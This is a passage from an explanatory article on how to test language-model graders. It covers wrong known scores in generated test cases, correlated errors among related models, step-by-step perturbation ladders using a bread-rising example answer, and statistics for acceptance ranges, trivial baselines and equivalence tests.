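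Ballı also recommends reporting the average length of the generated answers, the share that copy the source answer, and the share that are fragments or start with a conversational opening. A program can check these for every item, so they work as partial oracles. If more than a single-digit percentage of a group is malformed, Ballı would fix or drop the group before using it. That cutoff is rather lenient for a test of graders, since wrong known scores on 9% of the items could make a perfect grader look wrong 9% of the time.

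### Other ways a known score can be wrong

The original answer may already have a flaw. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to particular cases. In one, a program calculated the reference answers to tax questions but ignored an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gave a negative result. For one taxpayer, this turned a $703 tax bill into a $387 refund, so the benchmark rejected the right answer. Correcting the mistake changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Rerunning the faulty program would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have produced the same wrong answers.

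Questions by human experts can have flaws too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It verified 668 as they stood, revised and verified another 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. In the bread example, a strict marker might give the original only 8 because "faster at 30 °C than at 10 °C" only implies that warmth helps. Every version that keeps the sentence would then have a known score two marks too high.

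Some edits meant to introduce a fault do no harm. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system in which a language model plants privacy faults in code. Of 9,095 altered programs that still built and passed their existing tests, 25% were identical to the original. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, 61% of the harmless edits only added a comment, such as one describing a bug that didn't exist.

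Other edits damage more of the answer than the tester intended. If the bread answer says that yeast "takes in carbon dioxide", the later statement that gluten "traps the gas" no longer makes much sense. A strict marker might take off marks for both points, making the answer worth 6 rather than 8. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *FLAWS*, where they had language models plant errors in scientific papers. Changing the description of an algorithm's goal, for example, could also make a claim about its running time wrong, so they had a model list every passage that each planted error affected.

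Two defects can also cancel each other out. Xiao and Cai found a tax program that counted a taxpayer's father twice and left out the taxpayer. Each person was worth a $2,000 exemption, so the total was still the correct $4,000. This can also happen when editing the bread answer's sentence "It works faster at 30 °C than at 10 °C". Changing "faster" to "slower" makes it false, and so does swapping the temperatures, but doing both gives "It works slower at 10 °C than at 30 °C", which is true. A tester who adds up the deductions for the separate edits would take four marks off an answer that should lose none.

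Finally, the rubric may not penalise the defect. If a tester adds the false claim that yeast is an animal, the bread answer still deserves 10, because it makes all five points and the rubric takes nothing off for other mistakes. Xiao and Cai found the same problem in an automated check of an office task. The agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget covered it. Replies that left out or reversed the budget decision got full marks as long as the totals were right. A tester who planted that error would wrongly expect a lower score.

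### Programs, models and people as checkers

Simple programs can catch many of these errors. Meta's researchers first used only a language model to find harmless edits, and it found 47% of them. When they also removed comments and discarded any program identical to its original, the combined process found 96%. Precision, the share of flagged edits that really were harmless, rose from 79% to 95%. Another program looks for identical items with different labels. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of such items in a benchmark of rule violations. At least one label in each group must be wrong, unless the items differ in some way that isn't shown to the grader.

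Validator models can read for meaning, but they may approve almost everything. Xi and colleagues asked a fresh copy of each writing model to reject planted errors whose wording made them obvious or that only restated a known limitation of the paper. The copies rejected 17 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4,025 errors and 49 of GPT-5's 9,154. People later judged a sample of the errors that passed every filter and found that 6 of 59 from Gemini and 2 of 59 from GPT-5 were not real errors. Another filter may have raised these shares, because it discarded any error that the writing model could find again, and a model is unlikely to find an error that isn't there. Making a test harder in this way can leave it with a larger share of wrong labels.

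When models disagree with a label, the label is worth checking, but the disagreement alone is not a good reason to change it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the label. A GPT-5.4 verifier then checked the flagged questions against authoritative sources and judged the original label wrong in 23.8% of cases and right in 65.4%. Replacing every flagged label with the models' most common answer would have introduced far more errors than it removed.

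Human review is slower but sometimes necessary. RAND's reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 degraded agent records. People can also be consistent when the question is narrow. When Xi and colleagues checked 58 planted errors more closely, the two annotators for each error always agreed on whether it was valid. A sensible order is to run the programs on every item, have a model flag doubtful ones, and give people the flagged items along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample is essential because reviewing only the flagged items would not reveal any problems the model missed.

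### When the models are related

Checking becomes circular when related models write the items, validate them and are then tested as graders. Suppose a model tries to add an error to the bread answer by changing "network of gluten" to "network of protein". Gluten is made of protein, so a teacher might still give full marks. If a related validator accepts the known score of 8 and a related grader also gives 8, the grader looks accurate. An unrelated grader that gives 10 may be right but will look too generous.

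In the *Judge Reliability Harness* experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote most of the edits and Gemini 3 Pro validated them. The graders included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from the same model families. There is no obvious sign that this overlap decided the results, since Llama 4 Maverick did best or nearly best and no model from its family wrote or validated the edits. But most tests had only about ten items, so a modest advantage for related graders would be hard to detect.

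One precaution is to use models from different families. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system that generates exam questions, does this for its most important roles. It also limits its validator to surface checks, such as whether a question is ambiguous, to reduce the influence of the validator's reasoning errors.

Models from different families still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model's answers served as the answer key, models weaker than it scored too high, especially those related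 to it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among graders that choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. The average correlation between their errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.56. A standard approximation converts this into an equivalent number of independent graders:

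$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2\times 0.56} \approx 1.4.$$

By this measure, approval from all three graders provides little more evidence than approval from one. Some of the shared errors may be wrong labels in the benchmark, since accurate graders would all disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker graders, but those graders were wrong on more than a third of the items. For graders that are wrong on only 8%, a few bad labels could change the correlation substantially.

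Adding weaker models from other families makes a panel's errors more independent but can make the panel less accurate. In the same experiment, a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

Mughal and Bilal argue that a verdict deserves no more trust than the source of its authority, and that agreement among outputs from a single model is a particularly weak source. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the graders' accuracy and find the mistakes they share. For the bread grader, these could be a few dozen answers that teachers have checked against the rubric. If graders related to the model that wrote the cases do much worse on these answers than on the generated ones, and unrelated graders don't, the generated cases probably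 favour the related graders.

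## Series of answers made worse step by step

A single damaged answer shows whether a grader detects one fault. A tester can also damage a trusted answer in several steps and have the grader score every version, to see whether the scores keep falling as the answer gets worse. Such a series is called a perturbation ladder, and each version is a rung. The six bread answers, which range from all five points down to none, form one such ladder.

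### Known marks or only a known order

The bread ladder has known marks because each step removes a point worth two marks. In many other ladders, only the order of the answers is known. If a program deletes 10 random letters from one copy of a summary and 50 from another, the second copy is surely worse, but nobody can say how many marks either should lose. The same is true when a model introduces mild, moderate and severe errors. Such ladders can test whether a grader ranks answers properly, but not whether its marks are right.

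Sometimes the intended order of the answers is doubtful. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels, by telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in precision, completeness and four other respects. When practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs, they chose the one from the higher level only 66.9% of the time. In some of the other pairs the lawyers may have been right, since a model told to write an excellent answer can still write a mediocre one.

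Length can also reveal the intended order. In the same study, the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and some of the lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% for the original pairs. The rewriting may have improved the weaker answers as well as lengthening them, so the lawyers weren't necessarily biased toward longer answers. But the original answers couldn't show whether a grader was responding to quality or length.

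The bread ladder has the same weakness if the tester only deletes sentences, because a program that counts words would put all six rungs in the right order. Replacing each deleted sentence with a harmless remark of the same length solves this. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built a ladder much like this one, with ten tasks and five requirements per task. The two answers in a pair differed in length by at most about 7%, and an answer that met all five requirements was four words shorter than one that met none.

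The tester should also vary which point each ladder removes first. If every ladder starts by removing the oven point and the score doesn't fall, the grader may be insensitive to small faults in strong answers, or it may ignore the oven point in particular. The tester could distinguish these explanations with five ladders that each start by removing a different point.

### The right order with the wrong marks

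Suppose the tester builds ladders from 50 good answers to the bread question, and the grader gives the following average scores.

| Points present | Known score | Mean score given | Error | Drop from previous rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8.8 | −1.2 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 7.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.8 | +1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.9 | +2.9 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.1 | +4.1 | 0.8 |

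The average score falls at every step, so its rank correlation with the known scores is a perfect 1, but the marks are wrong at almost every level. The grader deducts about one mark for each missing point instead of two, and it gives an answer with no correct points 4.1, slightly more than an answer with two points deserves. This is called compression, which means that the grader uses a narrower range of scores than the quality of the work warrants. Fitting a line to the six averages would describe the compression more exactly, but that requires known marks. If only the correct order of the answers were known, this test would not reveal the error.

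### What each statistic measures

The most common summary of such a series is the rank correlation between the scores and the level of damage. For example, *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) tests a grader that checks how well software has outlined power lines in drone photographs. The paper corrupts the photographs by increasing amounts and calculates Spearman's correlation between the severity of the corruption and the average drop in score. The correlation is 1 if each extra level of damage lowers the average score further, regardless of how much.

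A more demanding measure is the share of neighbouring pairs of rungs that the grader puts in the right order. Fifty bread ladders provide 250 such pairs. The tester needs a rule for ties, and published studies use different ones. Usami and colleagues count a tie as a miss, and Yang and colleagues count it as half a success. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a full success. A grader that gives every answer a 7 would therefore score 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on the rule.

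Testers can use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether a drop in score between two rungs could be due to chance. For each answer, they subtract the damaged version's score from the original's. They discard the zeros, rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring sign, and add up the ranks of the positive ones. If the damage made no difference to the grader, each remaining difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is the probability of a total at least this high under that assumption, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

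A grader can show a statistically significant drop in scores and still miss most of the damage. Suppose it marks 100 answers with a point missing, takes one mark off ten of them and gives the other 90 the same score as the originals. All ten scores that changed went down. If rises and drops were equally likely, the chance of that would be $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001, so the grader easily passes the significance test.

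The standardised mean difference measures how large the drop is compared with the spread of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\mu' - \mu}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2)/2}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the original answers' scores, and $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are those of the damaged answers. If the standard deviation on every rung of the bread ladder is 1.5 marks, $d$ is −0.6 for the first step and −3.1 for the whole ladder. Unlike a p-value, $d$ does not look stronger just because the tester adds more answers. But it can't reveal compression, because a grader that halved all its scores would halve both the drop and the standard deviation, leaving $d$ unchanged.

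### When the ladder passes but neighbouring rungs look alike

If a grader gave the six bread answers 9, 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3, it would separate only one of the five neighbouring pairs, but its rank correlation with the known scores would still be 0.88 (tied answers share their average rank). A tester who required a correlation of 0.8 would accept this grader.

Averaging can hide the problem even when the correlation is perfect. Take the compressed grader from the table above, and suppose that its scores on each rung follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 marks and vary independently. For two answers whose rungs average one mark apart, the better answer gets the higher score with probability

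$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{1.5\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.68,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The grader therefore gets about a third of these comparisons wrong. The averages of 50 answers per rung, however, will be in the right order more than 99.9% of the time. The top and bottom rungs, which are 4.7 marks apart, are also easy, and even single answers from them will be in the right order about 99% of the time.

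Yang and colleagues found this pattern among their lawyers. Individual choices were right only 66.9% of the time, but when they pooled all the choices for each task, the average rank correlation was 0.908. They explain that pooling can recover the right order as long as people choose the better answer more often than not and their mistakes are reasonably independent. The pooled result may be enough for a developer comparing two systems over hundreds of answers, but a student whose work gets one mark depends on the accuracy of single judgments.

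Pooling doesn't always help. When GPT-5.4 compared the same levels, its pooled choices put good answers above intermediate ones on 86.7% of tasks, but excellent answers above good ones on only 56.7%. When it scored answers with the lawyers' rubrics instead, the average rank correlation was −0.25, so it tended to reverse the intended order. Deductions for faults cancelled out the extra points that better answers earned. When the answers have a known order but no known scores, it is hard to tell whether such a failure comes from the grader, the rubric or the answers.

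The series of answers used by Usami and colleagues shows how much the size of the step matters. They gave three older open models pairs of answers and asked which was better. When the answers differed by five requirements, all three models were always right, so a test of only the best and worst answers would have made them all look perfect. When the answers differed by one requirement, Llama-3.1-8B was right 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%.

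Usami and colleagues also compared answers that met the same requirements in different words, so the right verdict was a tie. Qwen2.5-14B, which had made no errors on the smallest step, picked a winner 99% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B did so 26% of the time. A stricter prompt reduced this to zero, but the model then detected only half of the one-requirement differences and marked the rest as ties. A ladder should therefore include some equal answers, so the tester can tell whether a sensitive grader also reports differences that don't exist.

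### Tests of damaged answers in 2024

Three studies from 2024 made damaged answers a standard way to test language models as graders, although none analysed a full series of answers made worse step by step. In June, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) introduced a test set called FBI in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. They began with 500 prompts and answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and had the same model damage the answers in 22 ways, such as misspelling words, replacing facts or using the wrong formula. Students checked each damaged answer against the original. The final set had 1,884 damaged answers and 516 with harmless edits.

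FBI counts how often a grader's score changes. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt and with one that included a rubric.

| Answers | Score changed, simple prompt | Score changed, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged long-form writing | 43% | 15% |
| Damaged factual answers | 46% | 27% |
| Damaged instruction following | 43% | 20% |
| Damaged reasoning | 75% | 67% |
| Harmless edits | 29% | 4% |

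Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo is not a good evaluator and that simpler prompts work better than rubrics for scoring single answers. The last row casts doubt on the second conclusion, because the grader with the simple prompt also changed its score after 29% of harmless edits. Many of its apparent detections may therefore have been ordinary instability. If the last row is subtracted from the others, as Ghafouri does with false alarms, the rubric does better on everything except long-form writing. The subtraction is rough, since the harmless edits included paraphrases of whole answers. The rubric prompt also used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room for small deductions.

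Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DHP Benchmark*, added levels of damage. For each of six datasets they took 100 texts and damaged them in several ways, often to both a minor and a major degree. For news summaries, for example, minor damage meant deleting 10 letters and major damage meant deleting 50. They compared each damaged set with the originals using the Wilcoxon test, and converted the p-value into a "discernment score":

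$$D = \log_{0.05}(p).$$

A $D$ of 1 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and a $D$ of 2 to 0.0025. Most graders had an average $D$ above 1. GPT-4 Turbo did best, so Wang and colleagues recommend it as a grader.

The two studies thus reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same model. They used different tasks and different damage, but the choice of statistic alone could produce such a disagreement. FBI counts the individual answers on which the grader failed, while DHP tests whether scores fell significantly across 100 answers. The grader described earlier, which missed the damage in 90 of 100 answers, would get a $D$ of 2.3. DHP also compares minor and major damage only with the original, so it does not test whether major damage scores lower than minor damage, as a test using a series of worsening answers would.

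DHP also measures whether a grader lowers the right score, which is particularly useful for rubrics. Ten experts said which criterion, such as fluency or accuracy, each type of damage should affect, and Wang and colleagues gave more weight to drops on that criterion. With this weighting, Llama 3 8B did much worse on translations, because it had often lowered a score for the damaged text, but not the right one. A bread grader could make the same mistake by taking off two marks for gluten when the oven sentence is missing. The total of 8 would still be correct, so the tester has to check the marks for each point.

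In November 2024, Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues published *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, which tested graders of peer reviews. They took reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and made three worse versions. The first left out every other sentence, and the second had GPT-4o fill the resulting gaps. For the third, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a new review after reading only the paper's abstract.

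A grader based on GPT-4o gave much lower scores to the reviews with deleted sentences ($d$ = −1.29) and moderately lower scores to those with filled gaps (−0.42), but higher scores to those based only on the abstract (+0.72). Xu and colleagues' own method, GEM, measures how much a review helps a language model predict another review of the same paper. Its scores fell in all three cases, by 0.19 to 0.40 standard deviations.

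The abstract-only reviews are a less certain test than the deletions, because removing sentences can't add information to a review, whereas a new review could be better than a careless human one. Still, reviews by a model that had read only the abstracts are unlikely to have been better on average. A ladder made only of deletions would have given the GPT-4o grader an excellent result without revealing that it overrates fluent text with little substance.

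### BabelJudge and MAWILE

In June 2026, KC applied each of *BabelJudge*'s five editing rules at two levels of severity. There were ten reference answers in each of the four languages, and each pair was shown in both orders, for a total of 800 comparisons. The only grader was a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It preferred the original in 83.5% of its decided comparisons in Hindi, 81.5% in English, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili it gave the same verdict in both orders only 48% of the time.

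KC combines accuracy, consistency and penalties for bias into a reliability score, which is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. The difference is 16.4 points, or 23% of the Hindi score. The paper describes it as a 23-point gap that accuracy understates, but the gap in accuracy is slightly larger than 16.4 points, at 17.5. The combined score therefore adds little to that comparison.

*BabelJudge* doesn't report results separately for the two levels of damage, so it can't show whether heavier damage was easier to detect. The two levels may not differ for one type of damage, which pads an answer with repeated sentences. The rule adds $\lceil s(0.5+s) \rceil$ sentences, where $s$ is the severity and the brackets mean rounding up. This gives one sentence at both severities KC used, 0.3 and 0.6.

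Hassell and colleagues reused FBI's approach with newer models in September 2026. The models' detection rates varied widely by type of damage, which the overall rates don't show. In one trial, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never detected an answer that broke the required format, but it did much better when the damage was a new requirement that the answer didn't meet.

The trial's rules were also rather lenient. On a scale of 1 to 10, any drop counted as detecting damage, while a change of one mark after a harmless edit counted as no change. A grader whose scores often vary by a mark would benefit from both rules. Applying the same threshold to damaging and harmless edits would avoid this.

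### Testing the statistics on simulated graders

Amram and colleagues at IBM simulated graders whose quality they set, to find out which of the many available statistics can distinguish a good grader from a poor one. This is harder to do with real graders because their true quality is uncertain.

The simulation contains only numbers. It represents 41 systems that translate old computer code, each with true scores from 0 to 30 on the same 100 tasks. Neighbouring systems differ by half a mark on average. Ten simulated graders then score the translations with varying amounts of error. The best grader is unreliable on 8 of the 100 tasks, and the worst on 80.

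The researchers compared pairs of systems using three statistics. A t-test checks whether the difference between two average scores is larger than chance would explain. The ordering share is the percentage of tasks on which the grader scores the better system at least as high as the other. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the grader's rankings of the 100 tasks for the two systems. It is the share of task pairs that the grader ranks the same way for both systems, minus the share it ranks in opposite ways. Each cell below gives the result for the best grader, then the worst.

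| True gap between systems | t-test p-value | Ordering share | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 marks | 0.07 / 0.29 | 64.8% / 57.2% | 0.79 / 0.48 |
| 1 mark | 0.00 / 0.13 | 74.3% / 61.1% | 0.78 / 0.48 |
| 2 marks | 0.00 / 0.01 | 83.2% / 67.5% | 0.75 / 0.48 |
| 5 marks | 0.00 / 0.00 | 94.4% / 79.9% | 0.68 / 0.45 |

Amram and colleagues reject the t-test because even the worst grader passes it once the gap is large enough. At a gap of one mark, however, the test separated the graders fairly well, since the best five had p-values of 0.04 or less and the worst three had 0.09 or more. A significance test can be informative if the step is small, which is another reason to compare neighbouring answers in the series.

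The ordering share distinguishes the graders at every gap, but it also rises with the gap. The third-best grader scored about 80% on systems two marks apart, and the worst grader scored about the same on systems five marks apart. A figure of 80% therefore means little unless the gap is also given, and two graders should be compared on the same series of answers.

The researchers prefer Kendall's $\tau$, which depends much more on the grader than on the gap, and suggest 0.70 as a rough threshold. But $\tau$ measures consistency rather than accuracy. The simulated graders' errors were mostly random, and random errors lower $\tau$. A grader that only counted words could get a high $\tau$ if both systems gave long answers to the same tasks.

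The same approach works for the bread ladder. The table compares three imaginary graders. It assumes 50 answers per rung and bell-shaped errors, and it ignores the limits of the 0-to-10 scale.

| Grader | Marks lost per missing point | Standard deviation | Rank correlation of averages | Neighbouring pairs in order | $d$ per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on average, noisy | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 83% | −1.33 |
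| Compressed, noisy | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 68% | −0.67 |
| Compressed, steady | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 83% | −1.33 |

Rank correlation can't tell any of the graders apart. The other two statistics distinguish the compressed, noisy grader from the others, but they give the same result for the compressed, steady grader and the one whose marks are right on average. Only the marks lost per missing point differ between those two, and a tester can judge that number only on a series of answers with known marks.

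## Setting the range of scores that counts as correct

If a grader gives 7 to a bread answer worth 8, the error is perhaps too small to matter. Testers therefore accept any score within a set distance of the known score, and call this the acceptance range. Exam boards treat their seeds the same way. Rhead and colleagues explain that an examiner can carry on marking if their mark is within a set tolerance of the agreed mark.

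### How wide the range should be

The choice of range can be guided by how closely trained people agree. In a 2018 update, Rhead and colleagues reviewed studies of questions worth six marks. Exact agreement ranged from 46% to 75%, and agreement within one mark ranged from 87% to 98%. The spread of marks grows roughly in proportion to the maximum mark, but it also depends on the exam. For two exam papers worth 60 marks each, they estimated that 94.6% of marks on one paper would be within one mark of the agreed total, but only 58.7% on the other. The second paper would need a tolerance of three marks to include a similar share.

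These figures come from real student answers. The constructed bread answers are easier to mark, so a tolerance taken from exams would be too wide. A better tolerance comes from having several teachers mark the constructed answers, though the difference between two teachers' marks still contains the errors of both. If their errors are independent and equally large, the typical difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times each teacher's typical error, so teachers who typically differ by one mark are each off by about 0.7.

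Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used the difference between two trained markers as a benchmark for models that graded school essays. On a set of essays scored from 1 to 6, the markers' scores had a root mean square difference of 0.63. (This measure resembles the mean absolute error but gives large errors more weight.) The best model's error was 0.85. On three of the four sets of essays, no model matched the human benchmark.

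The range should also allow for variation in the grader's own scores. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores for a single answer had a variance of about 0.36 (a standard deviation of 0.6). Suppose the bread grader varies this much, gives only whole marks, averages exactly the known score and is never more than one mark off. The variance then equals the share of runs in which it is one mark off, so a test that required exact agreement would fail it by chance in about 36% of runs. The variation may be larger in the middle of the scale, since Yagubyan's answers averaged over 9 and had little room to score higher.

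Widening the range to fit this variation would be a mistake, because the most erratic graders would then get the easiest test. The tester can instead average several runs. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, from 0.6 to 0.3, but the test is fair only if the grader's users will also average four runs. Lowering the temperature also helps, since temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the run-to-run variance of Sunkavalli's models. Neither remedy corrects a grader that is consistently wrong. Sunkavalli's models needed at most two runs to give reasonably stable scores, yet most were still much harsher than the human markers.

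The range should depend mainly on how large an error would change a decision. If the pass mark is 6, an answer worth 8 can lose two marks and still pass, but an answer worth 6 can't lose any. Similarly, Rhead and colleagues found that the chance of getting the right grade in an exam dips near each grade boundary. With a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the share of all essays that a trained marker passed but a model failed ranged from 11% to 86% across Sunkavalli's uncorrected models. For a second trained marker, it was 4%.

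The widest acceptable range should depend on the decision the scores will be used for. The spread of trained teachers' marks then shows whether that range is realistic, and the variation between the automated grader's runs shows how many runs to average. If even trained teachers can't stay within the range, widening it doesn't help, because a single mark is too imprecise for the decision.

### Comparing a pass rate with trivial graders

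If the range is wide, a grader can pass many cases without reading them. On a scale of whole marks from 0 to 10, a range of ±1 around any score from 1 to 9 covers three of the 11 possible marks, so a grader that picks marks at random will pass 27% of the time. With a range of ±3, a grader that always gives 5 will pass four of the six bread answers, those worth 2, 4, 6 and 8.

The table shows the pass rates of such graders on the whole bread ladder. The last column gives the result for whichever constant mark does best.

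| Range | Random marks | Always 5 | Best constant mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9% | 0% | 17% |
| ±1 | 24% | 33% | 33% |
| ±2 | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| ±3 | 52% | 67% | 67% |

A pass rate of 67% would thus be worthless at ±3 but fairly good at ±1. To put the two on a common footing, suppose that a grader judges a share $s$ of the answers correctly and treats the rest as a trivial grader would, passing a share $b$ of them. Its overall pass rate is

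$$p = s + (1-s)b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{p-b}{1-b}.$$

With a pass rate of 80%, $s$ is 0.70 at ±1 but only 0.40 at ±3. Real graders don't divide their work this neatly, but the formula gives 0 to a grader that does no better than the trivial one and 1 to a perfect grader. A tester should always report $b$, the pass rate of the best trivial grader on that set of cases, next to the pass rate of the grader being tested. Where better answers tend to be longer, the tester should also compare the grader with a program that scores answers by word count.

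For some statistics, the tester also needs to know what value a perfect grader would get. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a common reliability coefficient, which measures how consistent the scores on a rubric's different points are with one another. The coefficient was 0.5223 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors, so the mediocre-looking value mostly reflected the set of answers, not the grader.

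Even a range of ±1 can let a grader pass when it misses an omission, because neighbouring answers on the bread ladder are only two marks apart. A grader that gives 9 to both the full answer (known score 10) and the one without gluten (known score 8) passes on both, although it took no marks off for the missing gluten. The tester can catch this by also requiring the score to drop by a set range between the two answers, such as one to three marks.

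### The ends of the scale

On a scale from 0 to 10, a range of ±1 around a known score of 10 contains only 9 and 10. The limits of the scale also distort averages. Suppose a grader is equally likely to be one mark too low, exactly right or one mark too high. It can't give 11 to an answer worth 10, so it gives 9 a third of the time and 10 otherwise, for an average of 9.67. The grader therefore appears slightly harsh at the top of the scale and slightly generous at the bottom, although it has neither tendency in between.

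The top of the scale can also hide a grader's failure to detect an omission, or make a grader appear to have missed one it detected. A grader that is two marks too generous would give 10 to an answer worth 8, but the full answer would also get 10 because the scale stops there. The grader would then appear to have missed the omission. Lower down, it would give 8 to an answer worth 6 and 6 to an answer worth 4, so the drop would be visible. If removing the gluten point from a full answer doesn't change the score, the tester should therefore remove it from a weaker answer as well.

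Invariance cases are better built from an answer worth 4 or 6 out of 10 than from a perfect one, because the score can move both ways. If padding a perfect answer leaves its score at 10, the grader might still be biased towards length, since the score had no room to rise. Similarly, an answer worth 0 can't be used to test whether a grader deducts marks for further damage.

Cases at the ends of the score range still belong in the test. Rhead and colleagues recommend seeds from the whole range of marks, including zero and full marks. They warn that a board could artificially improve its figures by choosing only seeds that are easy to mark. Reporting results separately for each known score keeps easy cases at the ends from hiding poor results in the middle.

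A one-sided range suits cases where the tester knows only that an answer must pass or must fail, such as a fluent answer about the history of bread that never explains why bread rises. With a pass mark of 6, a "must fail" answer can score anything from 0 to 5, and a "must pass" answer anything from 6 to 10. These ranges are so wide that a grader picking whole marks at random will, on average, get 6 in 11 of the "must fail" cases right and 5 in 11 of the "must pass" cases. A grader that always gives 0 will get every "must fail" case right, so the tester should report accuracy separately for the two kinds of case, as is done with sensitivity and specificity.

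### Showing that a difference is small enough

An acceptance range applies to a single score, but a tester may also want to show that a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase, hardly changes the average score. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that researchers often take such a result to mean that there is no effect.

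Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, the smallest average difference that would matter. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least this large in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule out both possibilities. With $n$ pairs of scores, an average difference of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of the differences of $s$, the two test statistics are

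$$t_1 = \frac{\bar d + \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt n}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

The scores count as equivalent if $t_1$ is high enough and $t_2$ low enough for each to be significant at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on one side.

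Suppose the bread grader marks 50 answers and a paraphrase of each. The paraphrases score 0.2 marks lower on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the tester has chosen a margin of half a mark. Then $t_1$ is 1.77 and $t_2$ is −4.12, and both are beyond the required ±1.68. The 90% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.08, within the half-mark margin, so the grader just passes. With ten answers and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would run from −0.90 to 0.50. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the tester couldn't rule out a drop of almost a full mark.

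The result depends on the margin, and researchers choose it in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and less than the typical disagreement between human markers. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) sets the margin at a fraction, such as half, of the natural variation between groups of human annotators. Both choices are reasonable, but neither shows that a difference smaller than the margin would leave a decision unchanged.

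Testers should choose the margin before they see the results, since any result looks equivalent if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the narrowest margin that each of its results would pass. In one comparison with 20 observations, the estimated difference was 0.06 standard deviations, but the data could rule out only differences of 0.26 or more. The paper rightly describes this result as excluding larger effects, not as establishing equivalence.

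A two-sided test can also fail a grader for being better than people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) measures whether adding a language model to a panel of annotators changes how well the panel agrees. The test is normally one-sided, so a model that improves agreement passes. The two-sided version is for cases where the labels should reflect how much people naturally vary.

Average scores can be equivalent even when individual scores change. If paraphrasing raises half the scores by three marks and lowers the other half by three, the average doesn't change, and with enough answers the grader will pass the equivalence test. The tester should therefore also check how many individual scores stay within the acceptance range.

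### Changing the numerical scale

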